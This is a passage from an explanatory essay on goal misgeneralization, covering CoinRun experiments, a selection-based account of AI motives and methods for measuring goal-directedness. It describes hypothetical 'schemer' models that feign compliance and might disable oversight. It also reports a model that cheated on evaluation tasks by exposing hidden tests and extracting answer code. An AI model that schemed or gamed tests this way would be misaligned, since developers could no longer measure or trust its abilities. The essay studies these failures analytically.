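Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe the general problem. Two versions of a program can do equally well in training and behave differently elsewhere. Which version training produces depends on the learning method's built-in biases and on chance, such as the random numbers it starts from. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a similar formal result. If two goals make the same behaviour best in every training situation, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one in new situations. The result does not establish how often this happens.

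The first experiments date from 2021 and 2022. Most used small programs that played simple games, though Shah and colleagues also found examples in two language models. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only reaching the coin was rewarded. The training levels varied, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the program was tested on levels with the coin in a random place, it still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

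Counting coins can hide this failure, because a player running to the right will often hit the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later experiment in which a program trained in the standard way got the coin in 59% of test levels, only slightly more than the 55.5% for a baseline program.

In training, the coin, the wall and the right-hand end always went together, so the program could have been heading for any of them. Langosco's team separated the last two by letting the program pass through the end wall. The program kept going right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. But the "critic", a part of the program that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so two parts of the same program had learned different substitutes for the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. Rare cases that separate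 the cue from the reward can therefore change what a program learns.

Shah's team found a similar failure in a program that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. The reward was correct throughout training. When the team replaced the expert with a guide that visited them in the wrong order, the program followed the guide and kept losing points, even though its inputs included its past rewards.

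These experiments show that a program can remain skilful while failing at what its developers rewarded. They are weaker evidence that the program has a goal of its own, because Shah and colleagues define the failure by behaviour and don't require the program to represent a goal. A program following a fixed rule such as "follow the other player" could meet their definition.

Better training reduces the problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes methods for limiting a program's worst shortfall from the best possible score, instead of raising its average score. Rare situations in which the wrong goal does badly then count for more. Programs trained this way pursued the wrong goal less often, but some still did.

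Knowing the goal may not be enough either. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a medical program that has learned the exact effects of two treatments. The first works for three patients in five and the second for two in five, so a program whose goal is good outcomes chooses the first. Developers then want to use it on patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a particular level. The table gives two beliefs about cause and effect that both fit all the training data.

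| Patients who do well | First treatment | Second treatment |
|---|---|---|
| In training, under either belief | 60% | 40% |
| With the added drug, under one belief | 80% | 20% |
| With the added drug, under the other belief | 40% | 80% |

An observer who knows a program's goal still can't predict its choice, because its past behaviour doesn't reveal which belief it holds. Bellot and colleagues prove that observers can sometimes rule out some choices, and that this is easier when the new condition was common in training. Familiar circumstances therefore also help by limiting how much a program's hidden beliefs can affect its choice, which the wasp example didn't show.

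### From selection to motives

Some researchers nevertheless try to predict an AI system's motives from what training selects. One essay proposed a method for doing this. Its follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, gives three main answers to the question of which patterns of thought would cause actions in training that lead to those same patterns surviving into the finished system.

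A "fitness-seeker" wants reward, or wants to survive training, for its own sake. A "schemer" wants something else, such as power, and behaves as training requires so that it can pursue that aim later. A "kludge" has a collection of narrower aims that happened to bring reward, such as flattering users or writing code that handles only the known test cases. All three behave identically in training if they perform as well as they can. Afterward, a schemer might try to disable human oversight, while a kludge could probably not carry out a strategy very different from those that training had rewarded.

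This reasoning applies the phenotypic gambit to motives. It assumes that training could have produced any of the three and compares how well each would have done. All of them would have done well, so the reasoning narrows the possibilities but doesn't show which of the three training produced. The follow-up also concedes that the model leaves out a system's own reflection, which might be the main source of its motives. The model also omits anything like culture, which explains much of what people want and could affect AI systems once they have better memories and exchange more information.

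Recent cases of cheating show how hard it is to infer motive from behaviour. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that it had detected cheating on its software tasks more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model used code hidden in its intermediate submissions to expose details of the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

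The cheating made it impossible to measure the model's ability reliably. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model can complete half the time.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

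METR considered none of these figures robust. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, though METR wrote that the review did not change its conclusions.

Strategic reasoning would predict cheating if training had rewarded passing tests by any means. But METR's report doesn't describe what training rewarded, and METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks also affects how often models cheat. Even if the prediction were right, all three kinds of motive would fit it. A better test would offer a way to cheat unlike any in training. A kludge would probably miss it and a capable fitness-seeker would take it, although a schemer that recognised the test could imitate either.

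METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so open, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR would be more worried by a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might only have learned to avoid detection. METR says ordinary tests before release can't determine whether it has, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

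### Measuring goals

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate lack of ability from failure to use it. Their measure is

(actual score − score from random actions)/(best score its abilities allow − score from random actions).

Suppose that random choices produce towers averaging 15 cm, that a model's measured abilities would allow 18 cm, and that it builds one of 17 cm. Its score is then two thirds. The researchers estimated those abilities by testing parts of the task separately. Most of the models, which dated from early 2025 or before, scored below 1. They often measured the blocks too few times when measuring was only one step in a larger task. This test is a useful check on the fourth feature, but it can't distinguish a model that isn't trying from one that can do every part of the task but can't combine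 them.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, to cross a grid to a goal square, and trained a second program to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves were right for the reconstructed grid. Many of its mistakes may therefore have come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. However, changing the internal activity had little effect on the model's moves unless the researchers changed every layer at once, so they could not show that the model was using this picture.

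Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, found stronger evidence of cause and effect. They gave a coding model lists of two to four tasks and recorded the output of 122 of its attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier text. From this they could usually identify the next task before the model began writing its code. When they copied the recorded activity into a run that used another programming language, the model carried out the same task, with different code, up to 96% of the time.

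An internal state that comes before the action and can produce it by different means is much closer to a goal than anything biologists have shown in *Nasonia*. But these goals came from the user's instructions, so the experiment doesn't show whether training has given the model any lasting motive, such as wanting reward.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs towards cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and an observer can always divide the possibilities further. They argue that looking inside a system doesn't help, because someone still has to decide what counts as having the goal. This is a good objection to a single score for how goal-directed a system is, but it has less force against a comparison between two particular goals, such as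 reaching a wall and moving right, which lead to different behaviour once the player can pass through the wall.

### Objections to the analogy

Natural selection works on many competing variants. Most AI training instead uses gradient descent, which calculates how to change each of a single model's internal numbers to improve its score, then adjusts them all slightly. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, compare this to selection from variation that exists only at the start, in the model's random initial numbers. Mutation keeps adding variation to a population, but in their view gradient descent cannot add more without damaging what the model has already learned.

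A single model has no rare rivals that could test whether its strategy is unbeatable in Hamilton's sense. Training can also stop at a program that no small adjustment improves, even if a very different program would score far higher. The objection is weaker for reinforcement learning, because the model tries different actions and so keeps producing new behaviour. One model can also reach the same equilibrium as many competitors if training scores its choices separately, as in the sex ratio program. Strategic reasoning should therefore work better when the best behaviour is a small change from what the model already does.

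The other objection is that language models learn a lot from human writing before anyone rewards them for completing tasks. That stage also has a score, but it measures how well the model predicts text. This earlier training can leave habits that don't help with the later task.

Arghal and colleagues may have found one. When they put a useless key in the grid, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. When two routes were equally short, it collected a key lying on one of them in 67% of runs. Someone who considered only how to reach the goal would not have predicted this preference. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. They did not test this explanation, but giving the key a meaningless name would do so. If the model then stopped favouring it, the association would be the likely cause.
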